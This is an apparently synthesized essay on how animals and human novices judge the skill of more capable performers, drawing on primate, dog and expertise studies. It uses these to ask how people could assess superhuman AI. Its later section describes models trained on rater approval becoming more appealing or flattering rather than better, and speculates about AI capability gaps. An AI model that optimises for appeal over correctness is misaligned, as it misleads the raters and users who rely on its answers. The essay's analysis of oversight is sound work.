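A better test would use a new box with a different mechanism, making the specialist's skill useful again without first giving the females more food. They would have reason to expect him to open it only if they credited him with a wider foraging skill, not just the ability to open the old box. Bringing back the old box would not be enough, since the females might run to him simply because they remember eating beside him.

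The test would also need a second male who had provided just as much food without skill, for instance because peanuts dropped beside him at random times. A female who valued the males only for their food should be equally likely to follow either one to the new box. If she chose the lever-puller, she would have to be using some information about how he got the food. Some females should watch from behind a mesh and never eat, since an animal can infer skill without benefiting from it. The researchers could then test whether any inference was global by checking whether females also preferred the lever-puller as an ally in fights, where skill with boxes doesn't help.

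Keupp and Herrmann's chimpanzee experiment, *Domain-specific inferences about conspecifics' skills by chimpanzees*, comes closer than the baboon experiment to showing that animals can recognize competence, because the chimpanzees preferred cooperation partners they had seen succeed on a similar task. O'Hearn and colleagues count this as behaviour matching, but if the two tasks shared little beyond the kind of skill they required, the chimpanzees must have made a broader inference.

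## Monkeys, apes and dogs judging the skill of humans

A baboon that watches a groupmate open a box is judging an animal much like itself, but a monkey or dog that watches a person is judging a member of a species that can do far more than its own. Researchers usually use human performers for more practical reasons. People can follow a script, so they can succeed or fail on cue and swap roles for the next animal, and they have no rank in the animal's group.

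### Twenty-four successes against twenty-four failures

In 2023, Hirel and colleagues tested ten Tonkean macaques and nine brown capuchins at the University of Strasbourg's primate centre. Each monkey watched two people it knew try to open transparent containers of raisins. One person always succeeded after about five seconds and emptied the raisins into a bowl. The other always failed and tipped the closed container over the bowl. Each person tried 24 containers in total. The monkeys had already handled the containers, so they knew that they could get food out of an open one but not a closed one.

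Each monkey then had eight chances to choose who would open a container for it. Each person held out a target, the monkey touched one, and the person holding it tried to open the container, succeeding or failing as before. The 18 monkeys that finished the test chose the skilful person in 85 of 144 trials, or 59 percent. They did no better in later trials than in earlier ones.

Hirel and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' choices did not differ from chance, but the result is borderline. The monkeys chose the skilful person in 85 of 144 trials, and random choice would produce a total at least that high only about 2 percent of the time. That figure exaggerates the evidence because it treats each monkey's eight choices as independent. The researchers' main statistical test doesn't address whether the overall rate was above one half, only whether choices changed over the trials. Seven of the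 18 monkeys chose the skilful person at least six times out of eight, while random choice would produce only two or three such monkeys on average. A few of them may have worked out who was better while the rest had not.

Many of the monkeys also had a habit of going right. They chose the person on the right in 65 percent of trials, and had done so in 69 percent of trials before the demonstrations. Since the skilful person sat on each side equally often, a monkey that always went right would choose that person exactly half the time. Suppose that 31 percent of all choices were pure habit, and that the others depended on the person and split evenly between left and right. This gives the observed 65 percent. If *a* is the share of those other choices that went to the skilful person, then

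$$0.59=0.31\times 0.5+0.69\times a$$

and *a* is 0.63. On these assumptions, the habit hid only a small part of the monkeys' preference.

Before the demonstrations, the monkeys had chosen the person who would later act skilful in only 34.7 percent of trials. Much of the rise to 59 percent may come from the way the researchers assigned the roles. Each monkey first made eight choices between the two people, who both offered it a raisin. If it chose one of them five times or more, that person became the unskilled one. This rule kept the researchers from mistaking a liking for one person for a judgement of skill, but it also guaranteed a low starting figure. A monkey choosing at random would, on average, pick the less chosen person in 36 percent of the eight trials. In the next eight trials, that person's share would return to about 50 percent without any learning.

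The monkeys started at 34.7 percent, almost exactly what random choice would have produced, and finished 9 percentage points above what it would have produced by then. The rise would be stronger evidence if their early preferences were real, but the starting figure gives little sign that they were.

The researchers also timed how long the monkeys looked at each person while both people worked on a container for 20 seconds. The monkeys looked at the unskilled person for 5.4 seconds before the demonstrations and 2.9 seconds afterwards, and at the skilful person for 6.5 seconds before and 6.4 seconds in the last test. The change in looking did not differ reliably between the two people. The monkeys seem to have stopped expecting anything from the person who failed, but they may also have been losing interest in the whole procedure.

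Even a clear preference would not have shown what the monkeys thought of the two people. After every four containers, a third person either fed the monkey some raisins from the skilful person's bowl or showed it the unskilled person's empty bowl. Hirel and colleagues did this because monkeys that never got anything might have stopped taking part. But a monkey could then learn that food arrives when one person works and not when the other does, which would be outcome-based assessment. The arrangement may also have made the task harder, since the monkeys had a reason to watch the person who fed them instead of the two people they were supposed to judge.

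### What an ideal observer would have concluded

To see how much the monkeys could have learned, we can compare them with an *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge that draws the best possible conclusion from what it has seen. Suppose it starts with a *uniform prior*, which means that it treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

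$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This estimate is the success rate the ideal observer would have seen with one extra success and one extra failure, which keeps it from becoming certain after a few attempts. The skilful person succeeded in all 24 attempts and the unskilled person failed in all 24, so the estimates are 25/26 (about 96 percent) and 1/26 (about 4 percent). The ideal observer would therefore choose the skilful person every time.

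The monkeys watched only about half of the demonstrations, but halving the evidence hardly matters. After seeing 12 attempts by each person, an observer would estimate their success rates at 93 percent and 7 percent. After one attempt each, the estimates would be 67 percent and 33 percent, and the observer could be about 83 percent sure that the person who succeeded is better.

So the monkeys had ample information but were limited in how they used it. They may not have connected the raisins with the person who had released them. They may also have known who was better but not cared much, because a wrong choice lost them only a few raisins. A monkey that always chose the right-hand side still got raisins half the time without remembering anything about the people.

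In the earlier study *Choose Your Partner*, Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025) gave five Tonkean macaques a cooperative task with two linked puzzle boxes. The macaques showed no preference for the skilled partner and did not develop one over 16 trials. Five animals are too few to rule out a weak preference, such as choosing the skilled partner 59 percent of the time, but a strong preference would probably have been visible.

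### Almost the same numbers, reported as a success

Placì, Padberg and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Long-tailed macaques extract statistical information from repeated types of events* that monkeys can pick the better of two people, although their figures are close to those from Strasbourg. At the German Primate Center, two people took turns trying to open a small box of grapes with an Allen key. If a person succeeded, she handed the monkey a grape. After watching both people, the monkey chose between them. Each monkey made one choice in each of 12 sessions.

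Twelve monkeys chose the person with the higher success rate 63.9 percent of the time when one person succeeded in 6 of 6 attempts and the other in 6 of 12. Fourteen monkeys did so 57.8 percent of the time when the records were 4 of 4 and 4 of 10. In a third version, each person tried to open two different boxes, and one succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts while the other succeeded in 4 of 10. The monkeys chose the person with the higher success rate 59 percent of the time.

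Placì and colleagues count all three results as above chance. They used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only, because they had predicted that the monkeys would do better than chance. With the more usual two-tailed test, the 57.8 and 59 percent results would miss the conventional threshold, and the 63.9 percent result would clearly pass. The two research groups differ more in their conclusions than in their data. Both sets of scores fit a weak preference for the better person, which is more believable because it appeared in several experiments.

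The grapes came from the person who opened the box, so these monkeys could also have been valuing that person as a source of food. But they were not just adding up grapes, because in the first two versions both people handed over the same number during the demonstrations, and the worse one needed more attempts. A monkey that preferred the better person must have responded to how often the attempts worked, or at least disliked the failures.

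The monkeys did much better with objects. Placì and colleagues also had monkeys from the same group choose between two coloured climbing clips. Touching one clip had brought a grape 10 times out of 10, and touching the other had brought one 4 times out of 10. The monkeys chose the better clip 89 percent of the time, but when choosing between two people with these success rates, they chose the better person 59 percent of the time. They improved over the 12 sessions with the clips but not with the people.

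The monkeys also did poorly when they had to choose between boxes instead of people, so judging people does not seem to have been the difficulty. In this condition, both people could always open one box but usually failed with the other, and the monkeys chose the better box only 61 percent of the time. Placì and colleagues suggest that the monkeys needed more time because the actions were longer and more things could have explained the food. They also suggest that monkeys may not think of the ability to open boxes as lasting, and so start afresh each day. If so, a monkey could notice who is better on a given day but could not improve its estimate over weeks.

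It probably helped the monkeys in Strasbourg that they saw a series of events. *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?* describes earlier tests in which long-tailed macaques had to infer what they would get from the mixture of items in front of them. Only one of the 11 monkeys succeeded in every condition, but they did better when they could learn from a series of events.

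### Dogs that watch people open things

Dogs depend on people to open doors, tins and bags, so they have more reason than a captive monkey to notice who can do it. The best-known evidence that they do was published in 2022 by Hitomi Chijiiwa of Kyoto University and colleagues. Chijiiwa told the science writer Karen Hopkin that they wanted to find out whether dogs notice people's competence and judge them on it. The Star's *Does your dog judge you?* (2026) reports that dogs paid closer attention when a person who had already opened a food container tried to open another with unknown contents. When the dogs could later approach the people, female dogs in particular preferred the competent one. According to Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2022), the experiment involved 60 dogs, and the effect depended on there being a treat.

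An effect that appears mainly in one sex needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If researchers test males and females separately, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one is almost 10 percent. The dogs may also have approached for a simpler reason. Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?* that the people in the Kyoto experiment stayed in one place throughout. The dogs may have gone to the spot where something interesting had happened to a jar, without judging the person standing there. Psychologists call this *stimulus enhancement*.

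Bastos and colleagues ran their own test with people who moved around. A dog's owner sat behind a fence with two gates. One person opened both gates in turn with a cheerful "Yay!", and another shook both but failed to open either. Each then stood beside a different gate while the owner called the dog. If the dog had learned who could open gates, it should have gone to that person.

The 20 dogs showed no preference. In a preregistered analysis, the result was about three and a half times as likely if the dogs had no preference as if they had one (a *Bayes factor* of about 3.5). Each dog had seen each person make only two attempts before its first choice, but that was enough for an ideal observer to be 95 percent sure who was better. The dogs did no better in a second experiment, where both people could open one gate but not the other.

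The test may have been too hard for the dogs. They had to remember which person had done what while both walked back and forth, and the owner's call may have made them forget. They also never went through a gate during the demonstrations, so they had not benefited from either person's skill. Bastos and colleagues designed it this way because a dog that got closer to its owner whenever one person opened a gate could have learned to follow that person without any idea of competence.

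In *Who to ask for help?* (2017), Piotti, Spooner and colleagues tried to solve the same problem by making the rewards equal. At the University of Portsmouth, 32 pet dogs watched two people work on a wooden frame that held three plastic bottles, each with a piece of dog food inside. The skilful person released the food by turning a bottle upside down and pulling out a divider, and the dog ate what fell out. The unskilful person made useless movements, then secretly dropped food in the same place from a pocket with a funnel in it. Both people then stood beside a piece of sausage under a basket that the dog could not remove. Dogs in this situation often look back and forth between the food and a person, as if asking for help. These dogs did not look more at the skilful person.

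Equal food rules out the simplest explanation for a preference, that dogs favor whoever provides more food, but it may also have hidden the difference in skill. The dog saw each person handle the bottles, and each time food appeared. A dog that ignored the details of the movements could reasonably conclude that both people were good at it.

In a follow-up with 48 dogs, each dog had only one person to judge. Dogs that had seen this person get the food out later looked at the person for a median of 9.2 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for dogs whose person had not helped. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. The unhelpful person had not tried to get the food out, so the dogs may have been responding to willingness rather than skill. Piotti and colleagues say they cannot confirm that dogs use skilfulness to evaluate people, although Hirel and colleagues list the work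 among experiments in which dogs preferred a skilful person.

### Apes and a man who gives false hints

Schmid, Karg and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes are sensitive to prior reliability of an informant*, tested whether apes apply what they learn about a person in one task to another task. At Leipzig Zoo, a man hid food under one of two cups in front of 33 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. He then made a sound like a chimpanzee's food call while looking under one cup. In some sessions he always looked under the cup with the food, and in others he always looked under the empty one. The ape then pointed to a cup. If it chose wrongly, it still got the food after a short delay, so it lost little by following a false hint.

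In the next task, the man sat between two objects hidden from the ape behind small barriers. Sometimes he said "Oh!" and turned to look at one of them. The apes were more likely to turn their heads the same way when he had been reliable with the cups. Schmid and colleagues think apes keep track of how reliable somebody is and generally avoid information from a person who has been wrong. This is closer to competence-based assessment than the monkey results are, because the apes seem to have applied a judgement from one task to another.

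However, the effect depended on the order of the sessions. Every ape met the man in both roles, and apes follow a person's gaze less as they get used to it. An ape that met him as reliable first might therefore follow his gaze less later both because it was used to him and because he had become unreliable. If he was unreliable first, growing used to him would reduce gaze following while growing trust would increase it. The clearest comparison is the first session, before any ape had seen him change, and gaze following in that session did not differ significantly between the reliable and unreliable roles.

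Some apes also trusted him far too much. Three chimpanzees still followed his false hints more than six times out of eight in their eighth session, and the researchers dropped them from the experiment. An ideal observer would have found the food every time by choosing the other cup, since there were only two cups and his hints were always false. The researchers expected the apes to guess, and their rules would also have excluded an ape that had worked this out and nearly always chose the other cup.

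The man had hidden the food himself, so an ape could not judge his ability from his false hints. An ape that learned to ignore him had learned that his hints were not worth following, which is useful but different from estimating his skill.

### Success in plain view

The presence of food predicts these results better than the species of the judge does. The macaques and capuchins showed at best a weak preference, after one person's success had brought them food. The Kyoto dogs apparently needed a treat to show a preference. Dogs showed no preference when both people's efforts produced equal food or when the demonstrations produced none. Outcome-based assessment would explain this, but these animals, like the male baboons, may have recognized a skill and had no reason to act on it. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so food may not be the reason. The apes are a partial exception,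 since they cared about a man's reliability when it made little difference to what they ate.

All the differences in skill were large. The better person always succeeded, while the worse one succeeded at most half the time. No animal had to distinguish someone who succeeds nine times in ten from someone who succeeds seven times in ten, or judge how good the better person was.

The animals could also see whether each attempt worked. Raisins fell into the bowl or stayed in the container, and a gate opened or stayed shut. The macaques may not have understood the Allen key, but they only had to notice whether the box opened. The people who failed were pretending, so their real abilities, which far exceed a monkey's or a dog's, did not affect what the animal saw.

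None of these designs tests whether an animal can recognize a skill it cannot understand. For example, a vet may choose the right antibiotic for a sick macaque, but the macaque knows nothing about bacteria and at the time experiences only an injection. If it recovers three days later, it would have to connect its recovery with a person it last saw holding a needle, and it might have recovered anyway. Researchers could try a gentler version in which two people each program a feeder and leave. Only one of them programs the feeder correctly, so one feeder delivers food hours later and the other delivers none.

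## What the animal experiments can and cannot say about people and AI

The monkeys in Strasbourg could see whether each container opened, and they still showed at most a weak preference for the person who could open it. That looks like a bad sign for people who have to judge AI systems more able than themselves. But to get from monkeys to people, one has to accept three premises:

1. Animals judging a more able performer rely on outcomes, such as food, and on cues, such as rank.
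2. They do so because they understand too little of what the performer is doing.
3. People will understand too little of what much more able AI systems are doing.

If all three are true, people will also judge an AI system's competence by outcomes and cues, and will misjudge it whenever these are poor evidence of competence.

### Few animals and easy tasks

The evidence that animals rely on outcomes comes from small samples. Melis, Hare and Tomasello had six chimpanzees choose between partners, while Hirel and colleagues tested five macaques in one experiment and 19 monkeys in another. If 45 percent of Tonkean macaques could recognize a skilled partner, a random sample of five would still include no such animal about one time in twenty. The 19 monkeys came to the test room voluntarily rather than being chosen at random, which Hirel and colleagues warn may have favoured dominant animals and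 those used to experiments.

It's also unclear that the animals relied on outcomes because they understood too little. The Strasbourg monkeys had handled the containers themselves. In two of the three baboon groups, O'Hearn and colleagues trained three males to work the lever, so baboons could clearly do the task. People are far more able than monkeys in general, but on these tasks the animals could easily follow what the performer was trying to do. When a monkey forgets who opened what, or always goes to the right, we learn little about how an agent judges work beyond its understanding. Unlike these animals, people will often have to assess work that they could neither do nor follow when they judge AI.

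Placì and colleagues found some evidence that monkeys rely on recent results when a choice gets harder. In one version of their experiment, monkeys chose between two climbing clips. Touching one had brought a grape 4 times out of 4, and touching the other 4 times out of 10. Whether a monkey repeated its previous choice or switched depended on which clip was better. When the choice was between two people with those same two records, it depended on whether the monkey's last choice had brought a grape. But this reliance on the last result appeared in only one of eight versions, and not in the more complicated one with two people and two boxes, so it may be a fluke.

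A better argument for the second premise doesn't rely on evidence from monkeys. A judge who can't follow the work can't check it directly, so they have to use results, cues or the opinions of others, and an animal without language can't ask for opinions. Using results doesn't take much understanding, since Hirel and colleagues list coral trout, a fish, among the animals that recruit skilful partners. People also seem to benefit from seeing results. Placì and colleagues cite studies in which adults handled probabilities better after experiencing events than after reading descriptions of them.

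### The baboon and the trainer

A female baboon who values a male because he brings food resembles a trainer who rewards a language model for answers that please. The two cases correspond as follows:

| | Baboons with the food box | Training on human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A female in the male's unit | A rater comparing two answers |
| Performer | The male who opens the box | The language model |
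| What the judge gets | Peanuts | An answer the rater likes |
| What the judge gives | Grooming | A higher score |
| Effect on the performer | He opens the box as before | The model gives more answers of that kind |

Neither the baboon nor the person rating an AI system's answers needs any belief about the performer's ability. The baboon has one advantage, because a peanut feeds her whatever she thinks of it, while a rater can like a convincing answer that is wrong. The baboon's situation is closer to that of a programmer who keeps an AI system's code because it runs than to that of a rater who likes how the code looks.

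The last row of the table is a bigger problem for people. Grooming doesn't teach a baboon to open boxes, but a rater's scores change the model. Suppose that the approval an answer gets is the sum of its quality and an unrelated appeal, such as fluency or flattery. If the two vary independently and each follows a bell curve, then an answer whose approval is *A* points above average has an expected quality above average of

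$$A\times\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance in quality and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance in appeal. For a rater who follows the work well, quality might account for four fifths of the variance in approval. An answer rated 10 points above average would then be 8 points better, on average, and 2 points more appealing. For a rater who follows it badly, the numbers could be the other way round. Training on that rater's scores would mostly make the model more appealing.

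The researchers in the animal experiments did not choose people for their ability to impress animals. In Strasbourg, they even gave the failing role to whichever person the monkey had chosen more often beforehand. An experiment closer to AI training would let monkeys pick their favourites from a hundred people over several weeks, then test whether the monkeys could tell which of those favourites could open a container.

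### What people have that monkeys lack

People have language, records, instruments and institutions, and they can design tests. These advantages count against the third premise, or at least make it matter less. Another advantage is that people will build advanced AI, whereas no chimpanzee built a human, as a commenter on the forum post *Are We Their Chimps?* points out. A developer can put the same question to a model a thousand times, change one word, or hide questions with known answers among the rest. A commenter on another forum thread, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, argues that people can test how an AI system would act by prompting it, and can do so more precisely than they could test a human mind, even if nobody can predict the answer beforehand.

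Instruments can make a hidden result visible. A sick macaque can't tell whether the vet chose the right antibiotic, but a laboratory can grow the bacteria in a dish and see whether the drug kills them. Records let people compare performers who differ too little for one observer to notice. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 60 operations by each of two surgeons to distinguish a 90 percent success rate from a 70 percent one. No patient sees that many, but a hospital can record the results. Distinguishing 99 percent from 98 percent takes about 2,300 operations each, so records become less useful as performers approach perfection.

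People also learn early to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the task. Placì and colleagues describe an experiment in which 16-month-olds saw a toy fail to play music and used who had tried which toys to work out whether the problem was the toy or the person. But the infants could hear for themselves whether the toy played music. Tests, instruments and records likewise depend on somebody eventually finding out what worked.

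### Could a gap as large as the one above chimpanzees open again?

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between people and AI can never be like the gap between chimpanzees and people. Any educated person can learn a good deal of physics, while no chimpanzee can learn any. Vinding calls this a change from zero to one and thinks it can happen only once. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent system could improve their predictions but couldn't repeat the step from no astronomy to some. Technology involved a similar step, since many animals use tools but only humans keep improving on what their ancestors made. Vinding attributes both steps to culture as well as biology, because early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science but nobody to teach them.

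Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't understand anything abstractly. People can, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around a star. People can already calculate limits on how much it could compute, and they know that messages between two such computers can't travel faster than light.

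Vinding also doubts that human abilities span only a narrow range far below what is possible. Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. An early beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible player. The best human is therefore much closer in rating to a perfect player than to a beginner, but would still score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the perfect player. Vinding concedes that chess is only one limited game. It also has a maximum possible level of play, as tic-tac-toe does.

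The opposing view is that human ability is not the upper limit of what minds can do. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Yudkowsky (2017) responds to an AI researcher's argument that runaway improvement in AI is impossible. He asks why such arguments wouldn't also show that humans can't far outdo chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees' failure to build a rocket doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon. He argues that people differ only slightly from each other compared with the range of possible minds, so the best human scientist doesn't show how good a scientist could be. Institutions may not close this gap, because people combine their abilities inefficiently. His example is a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players coordinating online under four chess masters.

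Yudkowsky's best example on judging competence is an air conditioner. Someone in 1517 who saw its design could not have recognized it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had language, books and universities, so a judge can fail to recognize competence even when the stronger agent has no ability that the judge lacks entirely. Vinding could reply that someone from 1517 could learn the missing law, while a chimpanzee could not. That difference is important, but it helps only if there is a teacher and enough time. Even without a lesson, the person from 1517 would notice a running air conditioner cooling the house.

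*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* observes that leopards often kill chimpanzees, so being the smarter animal doesn't guarantee dominance. A qualitative divide seems to separate humans from other animals, and the paper calls whether another lies above humans "a genuinely open question". One commenter agrees with Vinding that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, which leaves AI only the advantage of speed. Another thinks speed might be enough, because someone who woke for one day each month, while everyone else carried on, would soon be overwhelmed. A judge in that position would also struggle to track competence, because each estimate would be a month old when they next used it. Other commenters add that an AI system could copy itself within minutes and be an expert in every field at once.

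Yudkowsky and the commenters make a good case that a further gap is possible, and Vinding doesn't rule it out and warns against complacency about AI risks. Vinding's examples concern general understanding, but knowing that a computer can't send messages faster than light doesn't help anyone tell whether a drug it designed will work. The size of the gap may matter less, though, than whether the judge can see the result. A monkey can see that a box is open, but the valve patient can't tell which cardiologist is right, even though all three speak the same language.

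*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* expects AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. It rejects the idea, which the comparison with chimpanzees also suggests, that intelligence is a single scale with AI above people. Even within one area, AI may combine great insight with errors that few people would make. If so, the halo effect is a more serious mistake with AI than with people, because an AI's success on one task is weaker evidence of how well it will do on the next.

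### An experiment with sums

To test directly whether animals can recognize a skill they can't follow, researchers could show a monkey two locked, transparent boxes of raisins. Each box has a screen, facing away from the monkey, that shows a multiplication such as 17 × 6, and the box unlocks when someone types the correct answer. One person works out the answer, while the other types a wrong number with the same number of digits, at the same speed and with the same expression. In the visible condition, the monkey sees whether the lid springs open. In the hidden condition, a shutter covers the box before the lid can open. After every attempt, a third person gives the monkey one raisin, so that it stays interested but doesn't get more food with one person than with the other.

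The monkey then chooses who will work on a box whose raisins it can eat. Only its first choice between each pair of people should count, since later choices could depend on the result of the first. To imitate training on approval, the researchers would let the monkeys choose among a dozen people beforehand and give their favourite the wrong-answer role.

If monkeys judge people by outcomes when they can see them and by other cues when they can't, they should choose the person who can multiply when results are visible and their favourite when results are hidden. If they choose the favourite in both conditions, seeing the results isn't enough to overcome the favourite's appeal. If they choose the skilled person even when results are hidden, that person is probably giving them an unintended cue. The researchers should then repeat the test with people who copy numbers from cards without knowing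 which are right.

The experiment would need far more than 19 choices. Detecting a preference as weak as the 59 percent in Strasbourg would require about 240 independent first choices, although about 30 would be enough for a preference of 75 percent. Pet dogs may be more practical than macaques because researchers can recruit many more of them.

Adults should take the same test, with mathematics they can't follow in place of the multiplication. One group would only watch, as the animals do. A second would question both people, and a third would set them a problem whose answer the group already knows. If the adults who only watch choose as the animals do, the animal results are a better guide to people than they now seem. The other two groups would show how much language and testing help when the result is hidden.

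## Laypeople and novices judging experts

When two cardiologists disagree about whether to operate on a leaking heart valve or wait, the patient can question both, look up their qualifications and ask other doctors. The philosopher John Hardwig nevertheless thought that laypeople trust experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that the patient doesn't need to know the reasons for operating, only to have some reason to think they are better than the reasons for waiting. He names five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (such as credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

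### Arguments, numbers, credentials and motives

To assess the arguments directly, the patient has to know whether each premise is true and how well it supports the conclusion. Suppose the surgeon says that the heart is already enlarging and that enlarged hearts recover badly from late surgery. The patient can understand both claims but can't check either of them. Goldman calls such claims *esoteric*, and claims that a novice can check *exoteric*. The patient can still notice which cardiologist answers the other's points. But Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that in a long-running dispute both sides can find speakers who answer every objection smoothly.

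The patient could also count how many other cardiologists favour surgery. This helps only if the doctors are at least partly independent of each other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that counting them adds nothing. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that counting followers can still be informative, for instance if they chose their leader carefully. If a hundred doctors each looked at a surgeon's results before adopting the surgeon's opinions, their choice is a sign that the surgeon is good.

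Levy thinks novices can't judge whether experts reached their views independently. Scientists rely on each other constantly because nobody can repeat every colleague's work. People who reject mainstream climate science accuse climate scientists of groupthink. To assess that charge, an outsider would have to tell healthy reliance from copying, which requires knowing how much reliance is normal in the field.

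On Goldman's account, credentials are another kind of agreement, because examiners award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. A layperson who relies on credentials therefore has to trust the examiners. Ratings by colleagues raise a similar problem. In *Expert Status and Performance*, colleagues' ratings of a person's expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with that person's self-rating. Everyone may have judged accurately, or colleagues may have accepted each person's view of themselves. Levy adds that people on both sides of lasting disputes tend to have excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about climate change.

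Experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may arise because companies fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Evidence about interests doesn't help a layperson choose between two experts who both have something to gain. For example, a surgeon may earn money from operations and a cardiologist from scans. It also doesn't help when a whole field shares a bias, because a second opinion will have the same bias as the first.

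### Answers that anyone can check later

Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes use an expert's track record, even though checking it seems to require knowledge the novice lacks, because a claim can be esoteric now and exoteric later. A novice can't check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe when it is made, but can later see whether the eclipse happens. Where a track record is available, it is the strongest of the five sources of evidence, because the novice doesn't have to judge anybody's reasoning or reputation.

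Suppose a novice thinks there is one chance in 100 that a stranger can really predict eclipses, and that someone guessing a date would be right one time in 900. If the stranger names a date and the eclipse happens, the chance that the stranger can predict eclipses becomes

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times\frac{1}{900}}\approx 0.90$$

One correct answer to a yes-or-no question would have raised the probability only to 2 percent. It would take about ten correct answers in a row to provide as much evidence as the eclipse did, and even those can mislead. If 1,024 people guess at ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right, and a novice who hears only about that person will be impressed by what was only luck.

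A good record also doesn't show where the right answers come from. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a famous mathematician who answers any question at once. With Andrew's help, Max could build an almost perfect record. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, but someone who only wants correct answers could rely on Max as long as Andrew keeps replying.

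Few patients can check a surgeon's record themselves, but Goldman thinks verifying a few experts can give laypeople reason to trust many others. If some surgeons have proved their skill, the people they train and recommend are probably competent too. So credentials and consensus can rest on successes that laypeople could have checked. The inference weakens with each step away from the verified surgeons, since a brilliant surgeon may be a poor teacher.

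Levy points out that even a visible success may not show what a layperson needs to know. Brakes that work well after a repair show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed new ones. In public disputes, experts may disagree about the outcome even years later. One estimate attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, while other evidence suggests that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions. Levy also notes that a record that is easy to read usually settles a dispute. The disputes that still trouble laypeople are therefore mostly those where the record is hard to read.

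### Marking a better paper than your own

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that the skills needed to do something well are often the same ones needed to judge how well anyone has done it. In their third study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. The lowest-scoring quarter got 9.2 questions right on average but thought they had got 12.9. They guessed that their scores were at the 61st percentile, when they were at the 10th.

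Four to six weeks later, the 17 lowest and 19 highest scorers came back. Each received five tests other students had taken and estimated how many answers were right on each. The tests covered the same range of scores as the whole group's, and the students knew this. For each student, Kruger and Dunning correlated the five estimates with the true scores. The average correlation was 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers. The low scorers' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the high scorers' by about 1.8.

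The students then looked at their own tests again. The high scorers, who had underestimated their rank, raised their estimates towards their true rank. Kruger and Dunning think the high scorers had assumed that other students knew as much grammar as they did. The low scorers had just seen better answers than their own, but they didn't lower their estimates and, if anything, raised them slightly.

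A simple model shows why weak students would mark badly. Suppose a student marks a test by counting the answers that match their own. The marker is right on a share *a* of questions and the other student on a share *p*, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options. The expected share of matching answers is

$$ap+\frac{(1-a)(1-p)}{4}$$

For a typical low scorer, *a* is 0.46, and each extra question that the other student gets right adds only about a third of a mark. For a typical high scorer, *a* is 0.82, and each one adds more than three quarters of a mark. The low scorer would give a perfect test about 9 out of 20, and would give full marks only to someone who had made all the same mistakes. Real students can do better by giving credit when they are unsure of their own answer. An answer key would remove the problem, because students can compare letters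 without knowing any grammar.

Critics have mostly attacked the wider claim, known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, that the least able people overestimate themselves most because they can't see their own mistakes. Fortune (2023) reports that the lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62 percent of test-takers and the highest scorers 68 percent. If everyone had guessed 65 percent, the bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate their rank by 52.5 percentile points, and the top quarter would underestimate theirs by 22.5. The results would look like the Dunning–Kruger effect even though nobody had more insight than anybody else.

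Two familiar tendencies could produce this pattern. One is *regression to the mean*: people with extreme scores on one measure tend to have less extreme scores on another that is only loosely related to it. The other is that most people rate themselves above average. Kruger and Dunning reply, correctly, that regression alone would cause equally large errors at the top and bottom, but the two tendencies together explain why the errors are unequal. Their fourth study is a better reply. They gave half of 140 students a short training packet in logic after a test, and report that this helped weak students recognize how badly they had done. The encyclopedia entry *Dunning–Kruger effect* notes that many critics accept the overestimation and dispute only the explanation.

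Neither tendency explains why low scorers were worse at marking other people's tests. Thinking well of yourself doesn't affect which of five strangers you give the highest mark. Regression to the mean should have made the two groups more alike when they returned, so it can't have created the difference. The self-assessment result is less secure, because the low scorers may have noticed the better answers and still rated themselves above average out of habit.

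The marking result has other weaknesses. It comes from 36 students who marked five tests each, and the difference only just reaches statistical significance. Students who put little effort into the test may also have put little into marking. The low scorers also mostly marked people better than themselves, while the high scorers mostly marked people worse, so the experiment can't separate being a poor judge from having to judge someone better. But the low scorers' correlation of 0.37 is well above zero, so they could still tell, to some extent, which tests were better.

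### Looking up and looking down

Dunning later extended the argument from how people judge themselves to how they judge others. People have to judge expertise using knowledge that has gaps of its own, a problem he calls the "predicament of the flawed evaluator." *On Identifying Human Capital* concludes that most people fail to recognize genius in others, and that organizations have trouble spotting their most expert members. The review is selective and focuses on patterns of error, so it can't show how often people judge expertise correctly.

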